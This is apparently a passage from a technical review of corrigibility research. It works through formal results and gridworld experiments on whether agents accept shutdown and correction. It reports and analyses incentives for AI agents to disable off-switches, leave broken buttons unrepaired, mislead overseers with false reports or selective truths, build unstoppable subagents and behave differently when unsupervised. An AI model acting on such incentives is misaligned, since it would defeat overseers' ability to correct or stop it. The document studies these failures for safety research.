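Two results in *Human Control* describe conditions under which learning and uncertainty do lead to correctability. The first concerns a CIRL agent, which Carey and Everitt model as one that maximizes the human's true utility while learning what it is. They prove that such an agent is shutdown aligned, meaning that it always stops when carrying on would be worse for the human, if:

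- it has learned the human's values by the time it decides whether to stop
- it controls whether it shuts down
- the human never asks for a shutdown when carrying on would be better
- it knows everything the human knew when making the request, apart from the values it has learned

An agent that knows the values and has the human's information can work out whether a vigilant human would ask it to stop. If the human would, the third condition ensures that the request would be correct. The agent therefore expects to do better by stopping, and it has the control to do so.

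Second, Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown aligned agent must also let people instruct it, as long as it can never rule out that a request to stop is right and meets a few other conditions.

These results are hard to combine because the first requires an agent that has learned the human's values, and the second requires one that can't tell whether a request is mistaken. An agent that knows both the human's values and what the human has observed can usually tell whether a request is mistaken. Carey and Everitt say that the assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

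An uncertain agent that maximizes expected utility may also not be shutdown aligned. Suppose the agent at the stop button is 95% confident that the task is worth +10, its overseers err 10% of the time, and they ask it to stop. The request raises its probability that the task is worth −10 from 5% to about 32%. The expected value of continuing is still about 0.68 × 10 − 0.32 × 10 = 3.6, so the agent continues, whereas a shutdown aligned agent would have to stop. The second result therefore protects overseers only if the agent defers whenever they might be right, and maximizing expected utility doesn't ensure that.

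A more general result also counts against relying on uncertainty alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make a maximizer meet all the 2015 criteria across a broad class of problems, including ones where the agent is unsure of the world's state.

### The checklist

**Obedience.** An agent that leaves its power switch alone will stop when someone turns it off. But if the switch only sends a request to stop, the agent ignores it whenever it thinks the overseers' error rate is higher than its own chance of being wrong. For example, an agent that is 95% confident it is right, and thinks the overseers are wrong 10% of the time, would ignore a request to stop, although it wouldn't give up 1 unit of utility to disable a power switch.

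Uncertainty can give an agent a reason to keep its overseers informed. If the agent thinks its action is as likely to be good as bad, an explanation that lowers the overseers' error rate from 20% to 10% raises the value of waiting for their decision from 3 to 4. A confident agent may prefer to mislead them. If it is 95% confident that the action is good and their error rate is 12%, reporting honestly and then waiting is worth 8.3, while a false report that stops them from pressing the off switch is worth 9.

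Carey and Everitt also give an example in which a CIRL agent manipulates someone it is trying to help. The person has one of three preferences. The agent believes that if it manipulates them, they will report the next preference on the list instead of their own. It expects to do better by manipulating them and then correcting their answer than by letting them answer honestly. But if the manipulation doesn't affect their answer, the agent "corrects" an accurate answer and gives them the wrong thing. Their expected utility is −2/3, compared with 2/3 if the agent had done as they asked and 0 if it had shut down.

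An agent that maximizes people's expected utility takes into account the harm that stopping it would do, but it may still choose a plan that is harmful to interrupt if it thinks a shutdown is unlikely. Suppose one plan is worth 10 if it runs to the end and −20 if someone stops it, while another is worth 6 if it runs to the end and 0 if stopped. If the probability of a shutdown is 10%, the first plan has an expected value of 7 and the second 5.4. The agent chooses the first, although stopping it would then leave people well below a neutral outcome.

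**Repair of safety measures.** Suppose the button is broken and repairing it costs 1. At even odds, neither finishing the task nor switching off is worth more than 0. If the overseers err 10% of the time, waiting with a working button is worth 4, so the agent gains 3 by repairing it. At 95% confidence, finishing without a repair is worth 9. Repairing the button would bring at most 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, even if the overseers never erred, so the agent leaves it broken.

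**Subagents.** An agent that values its overseers' judgment has a reason to build helpers that also defer to them, but it loses this reason as it grows more confident. If the agent is 95% confident and its overseers err 20% of the time, waiting is worth 7.5. Building a helper that will finish the task after any shutdown is worth 8, after subtracting 1 for building it, so the agent builds the helper. If it gives the helper its current best guess as a fixed goal, the helper won't treat a later request to stop as evidence that the guess was wrong.

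## What has to be added to get a guarantee

None of myopia, low impact, mild optimization and uncertainty guarantees by itself that overseers can correct an agent. Three recent designs come with proofs, and each adds a rule about correction itself. One agent receives its reward as if it had refused every correction. Another must wait for a human's decision before it pursues anything else. The third is indifferent to whether its actions hasten or delay shutdown. Two of the designs also use myopia or low impact, so their proofs help show what those properties contribute.

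### Paying an agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way of turning almost any goal into one that accepts correction. In Hudson's model, the agent's goal is part of the state of the world, so overseers can change it, and shutting the agent down counts as replacing its goal. Overseers send corrections through designated channels, such as a stop button. Hudson calls a goal "corrigible" if the agent's best actions would be the same in a world where those corrections left its goal unchanged. A corrigible goal is also "interruptible" if the agent's best actions don't depend on what happens after a correction cuts one of them short.

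The original stop-button agent fails the test, because it disables a working button but would leave alone a button that had no effect.

Hudson's transformation has four steps:

1. Set the discount factor to 0, and reward each action with its long-term value under the original goal.
2. Let the agent refuse corrections at no cost.
3. Pay the agent what its action would have been worth if it had refused, whether or not it does.
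4. Add a small bonus for accepting.

As Ngo's equivalence implies, the first step alone doesn't change the agent's behavior. After this step, disabling the button earns an immediate reward of 9 and working normally earns one of 5, so the agent still disables the button.

Free refusal removes the reason to disable the button, because the agent no longer needs to pay 1 to prevent a press that it can simply refuse. The last two steps then remove the reason to refuse. With a bonus of 0.1, the figures are:

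| | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work normally, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Work normally, accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent works normally and accepts a press of the stop button. It earns a bonus for being willing to accept a correction, even if none comes, so it gains nothing by provoking one. Any bonus above 0 is enough, so designers don't have to decide how much to reward an agent for stopping. Myopia matters because an agent that counted future rewards would have a reason to stay on and collect them.

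The agent also receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so an action that tampers with the scoring can't raise its own score.

### What Hudson's theorems establish

Hudson proves that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any goal that doesn't value the agent's own survival for its own sake. Until someone first sends a correction, the agent does as well by the original goal as it did before the transformation. The proof assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever goal the agent has.

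A goal can be corrigible in Hudson's sense without making the agent correctable. Taken literally, the definition also covers the goal that results from making the agent myopic and doing nothing else. That agent's reward for an action doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, so it disables the button whether or not a press would work. Rewarding the agent as if it had refused is what protects the button, because this removes the advantage of avoiding a press from the scores.

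A form of myopia is still necessary for interruptibility. Hudson proves that if the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, every interruptible goal is "non-consequentialist", meaning that it has a discount factor of 0 and rewards an action without regard to its actual results. Roughly, the choice is rich enough if every action has an alternative with much the same results but a sufficient chance of interruption.

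To see why, suppose an agent can do a job worth 10 by two methods that are identical except that overseers interrupt the first 5% of the time and the second 10%. If an interrupted job is worth 0, the methods are worth 9.5 and 9 on average, so the agent avoids interruption. If the overseers finish an interrupted job themselves and the result is worth 12, the averages are 10.1 and 10.2, so the agent seeks interruption. Only an agent whose reward ignores what actually happens will choose the same method in both cases. Its reward can still be a forecast of consequences, as it is in Hudson's design.

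Interruptibility matters when overseers need to halt a dangerous action halfway through. If corrections take effect only between actions, a goal can be corrigible and still reward actual results.

### Where the transformation can fail

The guarantee requires that refusing a press not reduce the agent's payoff. Suppose it reduces the payoff by 4. Working normally and refusing is then worth 10 − 1/2 × 4 = 8, while disabling the button is still worth 9. The transformed rewards reproduce these values, so the agent disables the button.

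Interference also has to lower the agent's score before the bonus. If cutting through the button's cable saves the agent 0.1, it scores 10.1 before the bonus instead of the 10 it gets by leaving the cable alone, so it cuts the cable. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect, and that the transformation doesn't discourage interference that leaves this score unchanged. Overseers therefore need to build their channels so that disrupting them always takes some effort.

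The transformation protects only the designated channels. Suppose there is no stop button, but overseers cut the power at the mains with probability 1/2, and nobody has designated the mains as a channel. Working normally is again worth 5 and blocking access to the mains is worth 9, so the agent blocks access. Hudson wants agents to accept only designated corrections, because otherwise anyone could change the agents' goals. But overseers then have to decide in advance which routes they might need in an emergency and who may use them.

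The agent also plans as if nobody will stop it. Suppose one job is worth 10 but overseers will interrupt it nine times in ten, and another is worth 6 and will finish before they can interrupt it. The agent scores the jobs at 10 and 6 and chooses the first, which yields 1 on average. Hudson's performance guarantee ends at the first correction, so it doesn't cover this loss.

Designers can't calculate long-term values exactly in a real system, so Hudson suggests training part of the system, called a critic, to predict them. Accepting and refusing a correction have the same results when nobody sends one, so the critic can learn about both from ordinary experience. But a critic trained to be accurate might steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. Hudson proposes having two critics compete, so that neither gains by influencing the agent's choice.

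The guarantee has to be extended to cover subagents, because an agent might prefer a helper that overseers can't interrupt. Hudson lets the agent refuse corrections on its helpers' behalf, which makes a stoppable helper worth as much to the agent as an unstoppable one, and then applies the same transformation. A penalty larger than the whole range of the original values discourages the agent from creating uncorrectable agents. The proof assumes that designers know which actions create such agents. Hudson suggests listing actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, but that list would miss an ordinary program left running by mistake.

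### Ranking deference above the task

Hudson's agent has nothing to gain by avoiding a correction. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi instead makes waiting for a human's decision worth more to the agent than anything it could gain from its task.

The starting point is the impossibility result for single reward functions. Nayebi considers problems with three features:

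- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever
- a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as high as any normal reward
- disasters that the reward function mistakenly scores above 0

A maximizer won't shut down if it expects a reward above 0 from continuing to run. It will tamper with its reward when it can, since tampering gives a constant 21 per step, compared with at most 10 otherwise. It will also go through a disaster to reach a large enough reward.

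Nayebi's design therefore divides the agent's reward into five scores, in order of priority:

- deference: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off
- switch access: a penalty of up to 1 for changing the probability that the off switch works
- truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, and −1 otherwise
- low impact: a penalty of up to 1, using a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs
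- the task: a reward between −*B* and *B*

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of these scores. If *B* is 10 and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 0.5, weights of 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits but lies, incurs the full impact penalty and gets the worst task result scores 73 − 42 − 41 − 10 = −20. An agent that acts without waiting scores at most −73 + 42 + 10 = −21, even if it tells the truth, has no impact and gets the best task result. Waiting therefore always scores higher. The weights depend on *B*, and these would be too small for a task that could be worth 100.

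A weighted sum is still a single number, so the impossibility result may seem to apply to this design too. In the 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi answers that the gaps between the weights make the safety scores dominate the task. This resolves conflicts between safety and the task, but a high enough constant reward would still exceed any weighted sum. The proofs avoid this problem by using games in which the reward always follows the five-part formula, so the agent cannot tamper with it. Nayebi also suggests in the 2026 version that changes to the agent's values be penalized, but that would prevent tampering only if the penalty outweighed all the extra future reward.

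### What low impact contributes

Nayebi proves the main result for a single round of an off-switch game in which the agent can send the human messages. Every optimal agent waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum and only then pursues its task. This holds whatever the agent and the human each know and even if the human makes mistakes, so the result avoids the main weaknesses of relying on uncertainty.

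In the proof, the agent defers only because of the score for deference. The score for switch access adds nothing, because waiting never disables the switch in this game. Low impact affects only the agent's choice among true messages. The proof therefore doesn't support the claim that low impact alone makes an agent accept shutdown.

Giving the switch its own score also avoids a weakness of general impact penalties. Nayebi's low-impact score averages over several auxiliary goals. If only one of ten goals depends on the switch, the agent receives only a tenth of the full penalty for losing it. The separate score for switch access works like an impact penalty whose only auxiliary goal is that the switch works. Low impact can protect a switch this way, but designers have to name the switch and make the penalty for losing it outweigh the whole task. The agent would still need another reason to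 wait for an answer.

Truthfulness doesn't ensure that the human knows enough. An agent that says nothing gets the full score for truthfulness, and an agent that does speak can choose which truths to tell. Suppose approval is worth 10 to the agent, a complete report wins approval half the time, and a true report that leaves out a fault always wins it. If the two reports have the same impact score, the agent sends the second, because its expected value is 10 rather than 5. The 2026 version relies on the low-impact score to block misleading truths that lead to irreversible outcomes, so it may not block this omission if the fault does only reversible harm.

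Nayebi also shows that an agent can meet the formal requirements for corrigibility and still do harm. In one example, the agent's action is worth −2, shutting the agent down is worth −1, and the human always approves. The agent waits for approval and then takes the action, even though shutdown would be better. Nayebi has to assume both vigilance and caution to prove that the human benefits overall.

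### Many rounds and imperfect learning

When the game has many rounds, an agent might skip waiting now to gain something later. Nayebi's proof rules this out only if the advantage of waiting now is larger than any later gain. That advantage is at most twice the weight on deference, while the later gain could be as much as 2*W*γ/(1 − γ), where *W* is the largest total score possible in one round and γ is the discount factor. Because *W* is larger than the weight on deference, the proof requires γ to be below 1/2. Nayebi notes that for higher discount factors, increasing the weight doesn't help, and designers would have to limit later rewards in some other way.

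The theorem's conditions are even stricter, because they require the same of low impact. The advantage of minimizing impact is at most the weight on low impact, and Nayebi's other conditions make *W* more than 4.5 times that weight. So γ must be below 1/10, which means a reward two steps away counts for less than a hundredth of its value. The proof for many rounds, as it stands, therefore covers only an almost myopic agent.

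Designers would also have to train a system to estimate the five scores, and its estimates would contain errors. In a single round, the upper limit on the probability of failure rises in proportion to the error. With the weights above, if the total score is off by 0.01 and the chosen plan falls 0.01 short of the best, the probability of failure could be as high as about 15%. Larger gaps between the weights reduce this figure but magnify errors in the scores with the largest weights. Over many rounds, the limit grows by a factor of 1/γ per round. With γ near 1/10, ten rounds multiply the error by about a billion, so the theorem gives a useful limit for long tasks only if the errors are tiny.

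In these theorems, the error means the largest error over all possible histories. A small average error in training doesn't guarantee that this largest error is small, because the worst errors may come in situations that training never included.

Nayebi assumes that each subagent inherits the five scores exactly. If someone has modified an agent, no general method can decide whether it will ever break the rules. Someone could write a program that misbehaves only when some other calculation finishes, and no method can always predict whether a calculation will finish. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, but it doesn't show what the agent will do afterwards.

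### Ignoring when shutdown comes

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, looks for a design that lets an agent stay patient. His theorem about patient agents assumed that an agent can rank any two courses of events. He drops that assumption and proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a course of events up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A fact-finding agent with POST prefers finding 5 facts to 3 when the trajectories have the same length, but has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one. This differs from ordinary indifference because adding a fact to one of the trajectories doesn't create a preference.

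Thornley assumes that an agent without a preference chooses at random, which raises the worry that it might resist shutdown half the time. He replies that a competent agent never assigns a probability of 0 to running for any given length of time, because no evidence could then raise that probability. Both allowing and resisting shutdown therefore leave some chance of a short run and some chance of a long one.

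To explain how an agent should choose between such options, Thornley describes an ice cream shop where a wheel picks your flavor. If you have no preference between the flavors, you won't pay a dollar to make one of them more likely. Similarly, an agent with no preference between run lengths shouldn't give anything up to make a long run more likely, which Thornley calls neutrality. A neutral agent chooses one option over another if the first is at least as good for every length and better for some length.

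In the stop-button example, suppose disabling the button leaves a tiny chance that someone stops the agent anyway. The payoffs are:

| | Someone stops the agent | The agent finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0 | 10 |
| Disabling the button | −1 | 9 |

A maximizer disables the button because doing so makes the second column much more likely. A neutral agent compares the options within each column, so it works normally.

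Neutrality alone doesn't determine every choice, so Thornley derives a stronger version. The agent adds up an option's utility across the possible trajectory lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. It behaves like a maximizer that is certain it can't affect when shutdown comes.

Neutrality differs from myopia. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. An agent with a discount factor of 0 takes the dollar. A neutral agent adds up what each option earns in a short run and in a long run. The first option totals 1 + 1 = 2 and the second totals 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. Hudson's theorem about interruptible goals covers only goals that consist of a reward function and a discount factor. POST doesn't fit that form, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that is both patient and neutral.

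### When a neutral agent still resists

Thornley proves that a neutral agent never resists shutdown when some way of allowing it is at least as good as resisting for every length of time the agent might run before shutdown, and better for at least one. He thinks this condition almost always holds, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal.

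A neutral agent can still resist shutdown by accident. If the best place for a paperclip factory happens to be on top of the only shutdown button, the agent builds it there. Thornley suggests having several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

Another exception is when surviving would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one, while resisting yields 0 and 10, because an agent that resists successfully is probably powerful enough to make more paperclips. The totals are 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting, so the agent resists. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put almost no effort into resisting and would almost certainly fail.

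A neutral agent may also prepare in advance to resist shutdown if it gets good news. In Thornley's example, a coin toss decides whether an agent's last step would earn $0 or $3, and overseers will probably stop the agent before it can earn the $3. The agent can build a robot beforehand that resists shutdown only if the $3 is available. The robot raises the average payoff of a long run from $2.50 to about $3.30 and leaves the payoff of a short run at $2, so the agent builds it if it costs less than about $0.42. Thornley expects that such preparations will usually take too many resources to be worthwhile, and that when they take few, the agent will probably make them openly, so people can notice and shut it down.

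Neutrality can also make an agent reckless. Suppose an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and it earns another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Stealing almost guarantees that someone will stop it before then. The neutral agent still steals, because $2 is better than $1 if it is stopped and $102 is better than $101 if it isn't. On average, stealing brings in about $3 and the legal option about $100, which is the kind of performance loss Thorstad warns about. Thornley answers that overseers can still stop the agent and retrain it not to steal.

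Hudson objects that the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the agent has been told to shut down but has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying on anyway. It can use its last step to hand over its work, which is worth 1 either way, or to prepare its next job, which is worth 10 if it carries on and 0 otherwise. A maximizer hands over its work. The neutral agent counts handing over as 1 + 1 = 2 and preparing as 0 + 10 = 10, so it prepares for a job it will almost certainly never do. Designers can reduce the weight the agent gives to long runs, but they have to fix the weights in advance, so a shutdown command doesn't change them.

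### Comparing the designs

The designs rest on different assumptions. Hudson's needs accurate forecasts, free refusal and a complete set of designated channels. Nayebi's needs reliable scores for behavior in every situation, and for long tasks it also needs a very low discount factor. Thornley's needs training that instills POST, and an environment where resisting shutdown always costs something. On the five-point checklist, they compare as follows:

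| | Hudson | Nayebi | Thornley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Yes, through designated channels | Yes, if the switch works | Allows shutdown when resisting is costly |
| Vigilance | No reason to pay to mislead overseers | No lies, but silence and selective truths | No reason to pay to mislead overseers, with the exceptions above |
| Caution | Depends on the original goal | Low impact helps, but the proof assumes caution | Depends on the agent's preferences |
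| Repair of safety measures | No | No | No |
| Subagents | Yes, if designers can list the actions that create uncorrectable ones | Yes, if they inherit the five scores | Copies are neutral, but other programs may not be |

Thornley's guarantee of obedience is the weakest if the button only sends a request. The agent may lose nothing by ignoring a request, in which case it has no preference between stopping and carrying on. Hudson's bonus and Nayebi's score for deference both make the agent prefer to do what the overseers ask.

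None of the designs gives the agent a reason to repair a broken button. If a repair takes 1 point off the agent's score, Hudson's agent gets 9 if it makes the repair and 10 if it gets on with the task, and Thornley's agent gets 1 less for making the repair in both short and long runs. Nayebi's score for switch access penalizes any change in whether the switch works, so repairing it lowers the agent's score by 43 with the weights above. Hudson's and Thornley's agents don't value making correction possible, for the same reason that they don't value avoiding it. Designers could add a reward for repairs, but if it were larger than the points lost by breaking and mending the button, an agent that planned ahead would have a reason to break the button first.

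## Experiments in small simulated worlds

Several groups have trained simple agents in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares like a chessboard, and given the agents a way to avoid being shut down. Because these agents learn from rewards, researchers can use them to test whether an incentive derived in theory also appears in a trained agent.

### The original off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the test that most later work adapts. A robot in a warehouse has to reach a goal through a narrow corridor. One square in the corridor has a 50% chance of freezing the robot until the episode ends. Episodes last at most 100 steps. A button away from the direct route turns this interruption off. The robot gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point at every step, including while frozen.

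Researchers were still using the test in 2026, by then with language models as the agents, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026). The second of these gives the length of each route as 8 steps through the corridor and 12 by way of the button. The two routes are therefore worth:

- going straight to the goal: 1/2 × 42 + 1/2 × (−100) = −29
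- pressing the button first: 50 − 12 = 38

A maximizer presses the button, and would do so at any chance of interruption above about 3%. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them, so they judged the robot by a second score, hidden from it, that counts only uninterrupted episodes. The direct route gets 42 on that score, and the detour to the button gets 38.

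Neither of the two standard learning algorithms trained, A2C and Rainbow, had any of the four properties. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow ignored it.

The difference comes from how the algorithms learn. A2C learns from the results of its own current behavior, so every freeze lowers its estimate of the corridor's value. Rainbow is a form of Q-learning, which values a square by the best move available there. When the robot freezes, the simulation replaces its intended move, "left", with "up", which leaves it where it is. Rainbow records the move as "up", so it learns that going up is useless and still predicts that going left leads to the goal. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had predicted this result in 2016. But it depends on which move Rainbow records, and Leike and colleagues had to change their program to record the replacement move instead of the intended one.

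Rainbow didn't behave as well in a related test. In another gridworld, the robot loses 30 points of reward for taking a shortcut, but only if a supervisor is present, and it can see whether one is. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent. An agent can therefore leave its off-switch alone and still behave differently when unobserved, which would make it hard for overseers to know when to stop it.

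As Leike and colleagues point out, tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there isn't one. If an agent with one of the four properties disables its off-switch, even in a gridworld, then that property doesn't guarantee correctability. If the agent leaves the switch alone, this shows only that the mechanism works as derived in that world. Gridworld agents also can't write programs or mislead anyone, so their behavior is weak evidence about systems that can. The warehouse test covers only part of what correctability requires, because the freeze works without the robot's cooperation and nobody has to decide whether to use it.

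### Impact penalties

Turner and colleagues tested AUP, the penalty on changes in an agent's ability to achieve other goals, in five gridworlds. In one, called Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off-switch. Two steps aren't enough to reach its goal, so the best outcome is for the agent to shut down with its task unfinished. The other four test whether the agent pushes a crate into a corner, bumps into a person, puts a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocks a pallet on its way to someone.

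The main version of AUP used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and a penalty weight of 0.67. It planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Turner and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time. They also tested relative reachability, the earlier penalty on losing access to states.

| Design | Leaves the off-switch alone | Fails in other worlds |
|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | None |
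| No penalty | No | Crate, person |
| AUP, losses only | No | None |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | No | Pallet |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Vase |
| AUP without a model of the world | No | None |
| Relative reachability | No | Vase |

Relative reachability and the losses-only version of AUP failed the off-switch test because neither penalizes gains in ability. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass in all five worlds if it also counted gains and used the stepwise baseline. If they are right, protecting the off-switch depends more on counting gains than on whether the penalty measures goals or states.

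The version without a model failed because it compares acting with waiting for only one step, and after waiting it could still disable the switch. Turner and colleagues attribute the starting-state version's failure to the same problem with delayed effects. Both versions left the switch alone only at penalty weights above 1, which also remove any reason to finish the task.

The failures are firmer evidence than the pass. Each shows that an agent can have an impact penalty and still disable its off-switch. The pass comes from a single world in which the agent could predict its own shutdown perfectly and only had to let it happen. Finishing the task was always worth 1, so the experiments didn't test whether a more valuable task would outweigh the penalty, as the calculations for the stop-button example suggest it could.

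### Larger worlds without an off-switch

Turner later tried AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, die and spread by fixed rules. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. A side-effect score measures how much the agent has disturbed green cells, which do not affect its reward.

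Random goals would have been too hard to learn in worlds with billions of states. Turner instead had the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary goal. Turner compared this agent with one trained without a penalty using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

In the easiest building task, AUP caused 28% as many side effects as PPO. With more green cells to avoid, it caused 63% as many and also earned less reward. When the agent had to remove red cells, AUP caused about three quarters as many side effects as PPO. In the hardest task, where new cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward. A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state worked well in the static worlds, but in the hardest task the agent usually earned no reward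 with it. When AUP's penalty was weighted too heavily, the agent stopped moving.

The SafeLife experiments show that AUP can reduce side effects in complicated worlds without much loss of performance. They don't test whether the agent accepts correction, because the worlds contain no off-switch and nobody tries to stop the agent. The SafeLife agents also compared acting with doing nothing for only one step, without a model of the world. That kind of comparison failed the off-switch test in Correction, so Turner scaled up a different version of AUP from the one that passed.

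### Paying agents as if they had refused

Hudson adapted the warehouse test to the corrigibility transformation, which rewards an agent with the value its action would have had if it had refused correction, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent's path to its goal crosses two shutdown squares, each of which triggers with 90% probability and has a button that disables it. One square is a designated channel, and the agent can refuse its shutdown requests. The agent can't refuse a shutdown from the other square, which isn't designated. Hudson wanted the agent to disable the undesignated square but accept a shutdown request from the designated one.

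Reaching the goal paid 32. Hudson compared the transformation, with a bonus of 8, with four alternatives: ordinary training, a reward of 2 for accepting shutdown, a reward of 128 for accepting it, and an agent that couldn't refuse. Each was trained 64 times from different random seeds. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with the agent accepting a shutdown request:

| Training | Both squares active at the start | Only the designated square active |
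|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 89% | 92% |
| Reward of 128 | 9% | 9% |
| Reward of 2 | 6% | 8% |
| Ordinary training | 6% | 8% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 2% |

Since requests came 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted almost all of them. When the designated square was inactive from the start, they reached the goal in every run, so the transformation didn't make them worse at the task.

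The agents that couldn't refuse any request that reached them still pressed the button that prevented requests in 63% of runs when both squares were active and 80% when only the designated one was. Forcing an agent to obey gave it a reason to interfere, as in the stop-button example.

The result for the agents offered 128 for accepting shutdown is harder to interpret. That reward is four times what they got for reaching the goal, so a reward-maximizing agent would have accepted, and would even have kept stepping back onto the square until a request came. Hudson acknowledges that the agents didn't learn this. All of them had first practised on 512 episodes in which the agent refused shutdown, and they then had only 1,024 episodes of their own. The transformed agents earned their bonus whenever they chose to accept, even if no request came, so they had many more chances to learn from it. The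 low figure for the large reward probably reflects incomplete learning, and doesn't show that such a reward would fail with more training.

Hudson's second experiment tested changes of goal instead of shutdown. An agent gets 1 for every fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit is supervised, and picking it triggers an update request with 90% probability. If the agent accepts, a different policy takes over that picks only ripe fruit. The transformed agents should pick fruit as if updates didn't exist and accept any update that comes. Hudson trained each kind of agent with 32 seeds and tested it in 1,024 random layouts at each of three fruit densities. They accepted an update in the following percentages of tests:

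| Training | 60% of squares with fruit | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 97.7% | 98.2% | 95.0% |
| Reward of 64 for accepting | 96.4% | 88.0% | 74.4% |
| Unable to refuse | 30.0% | 47.9% | 64.5% |
| Ordinary training | 5.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

A large reward for accepting updates did about as well as the transformation where fruit was plentiful, but worse where it was scarce. Hudson attributes the worse result to how rarely the agent received the reward during training. These agents also often ignored a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one, so the reward had begun to make them seek updates. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. At the highest density, they picked an average of 0.3 supervised fruit, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents, and a third fewer ripe fruit.

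Both experiments support the derivation of the transformation, but neither isolates the contribution of myopia, because Hudson didn't test an agent whose only change was a discount factor of 0.

### Choosing at random when to stop

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to train agents to have no preference between long and short runs. Their gridworlds contain coins and a button that delays shutdown. In the main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The best coin the agent can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

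An ordinary reward would favor the long run, so Thornley and colleagues changed the reward in two ways. First, they divided each coin's value by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The best short run and the best long run then both pay 1. Second, they put the agent through the same world 64 times and reduced the reward for whichever length it had chosen more often. The multiplier is

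0.9^(*N* − *i*/*k*),

where *N* is how often the agent has already chosen that length, *i* is the number of runs so far and *k* is the number of lengths available. Suppose the agent has chosen the long run three times out of four. Another long run is multiplied by 0.9^(3 − 2) = 0.9, and a short one by 0.9^(1 − 2), or about 1.11. The agent can't tell which of the 64 runs it is in, so it can't simply alternate. Thornley and colleagues proved that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in a run of that length.

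Agents trained with the new reward came close to this. They scored 0.99 on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing evenly between two. Agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.20, equivalent to choosing the same length about 97% of the time. The agents with the new reward collected slightly less of the value available in runs of the length they chose, 90% compared with 94% for ordinary agents.

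Thornley and colleagues also tried leaving out the division, because designers of a real system might not know how much an agent could achieve in a run of each length. With one coin worth 1 and the other worth anything from 0.1 to 10, the agents still scored above 0.5 for randomness. An agent that chooses one length 89% of the time scores 0.5, so an agent can score above 0.5 and still choose quite unevenly.

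In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and tested the networks in gridworlds they hadn't seen in training. One of the two algorithms was A2C, which had learned to press the off-switch in the warehouse. With the new reward, the agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, while ordinary agents scored 0. They were also 11% and 17% better than ordinary agents at collecting coins in runs of the length they chose. The researchers hadn't expected this improvement, and suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training worlds too closely.

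An agent that delays its shutdown half the time has failed half the time by the standard of the warehouse test. Thornley and colleagues reply that an agent that never pressed the button to delay shutdown would prefer early shutdown, and that a more advanced agent with this preference might misbehave to be stopped. They want an agent that won't give anything up to change when shutdown comes. But their gridworld agents choose between runs of known length and can never give something up to make one length more likely, and no overseer asks them to stop.

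The experiments therefore test the premise of Thornley's argument, that training can remove the preference between lengths, but not its conclusion. Thornley and colleagues link the premise to the conclusion with an analogy. An agent that chose at random between lengths but gave something up to change the odds would be like someone who decides by tossing a coin and then pays to bias it. They expect training to eliminate such wasteful behavior, and proposed checking this in gridworlds where a button delays shutdown only some of the time. Cullen and colleagues have since tested the step from premise to conclusion, but with language models.

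### Quantilizers and uncertain agents

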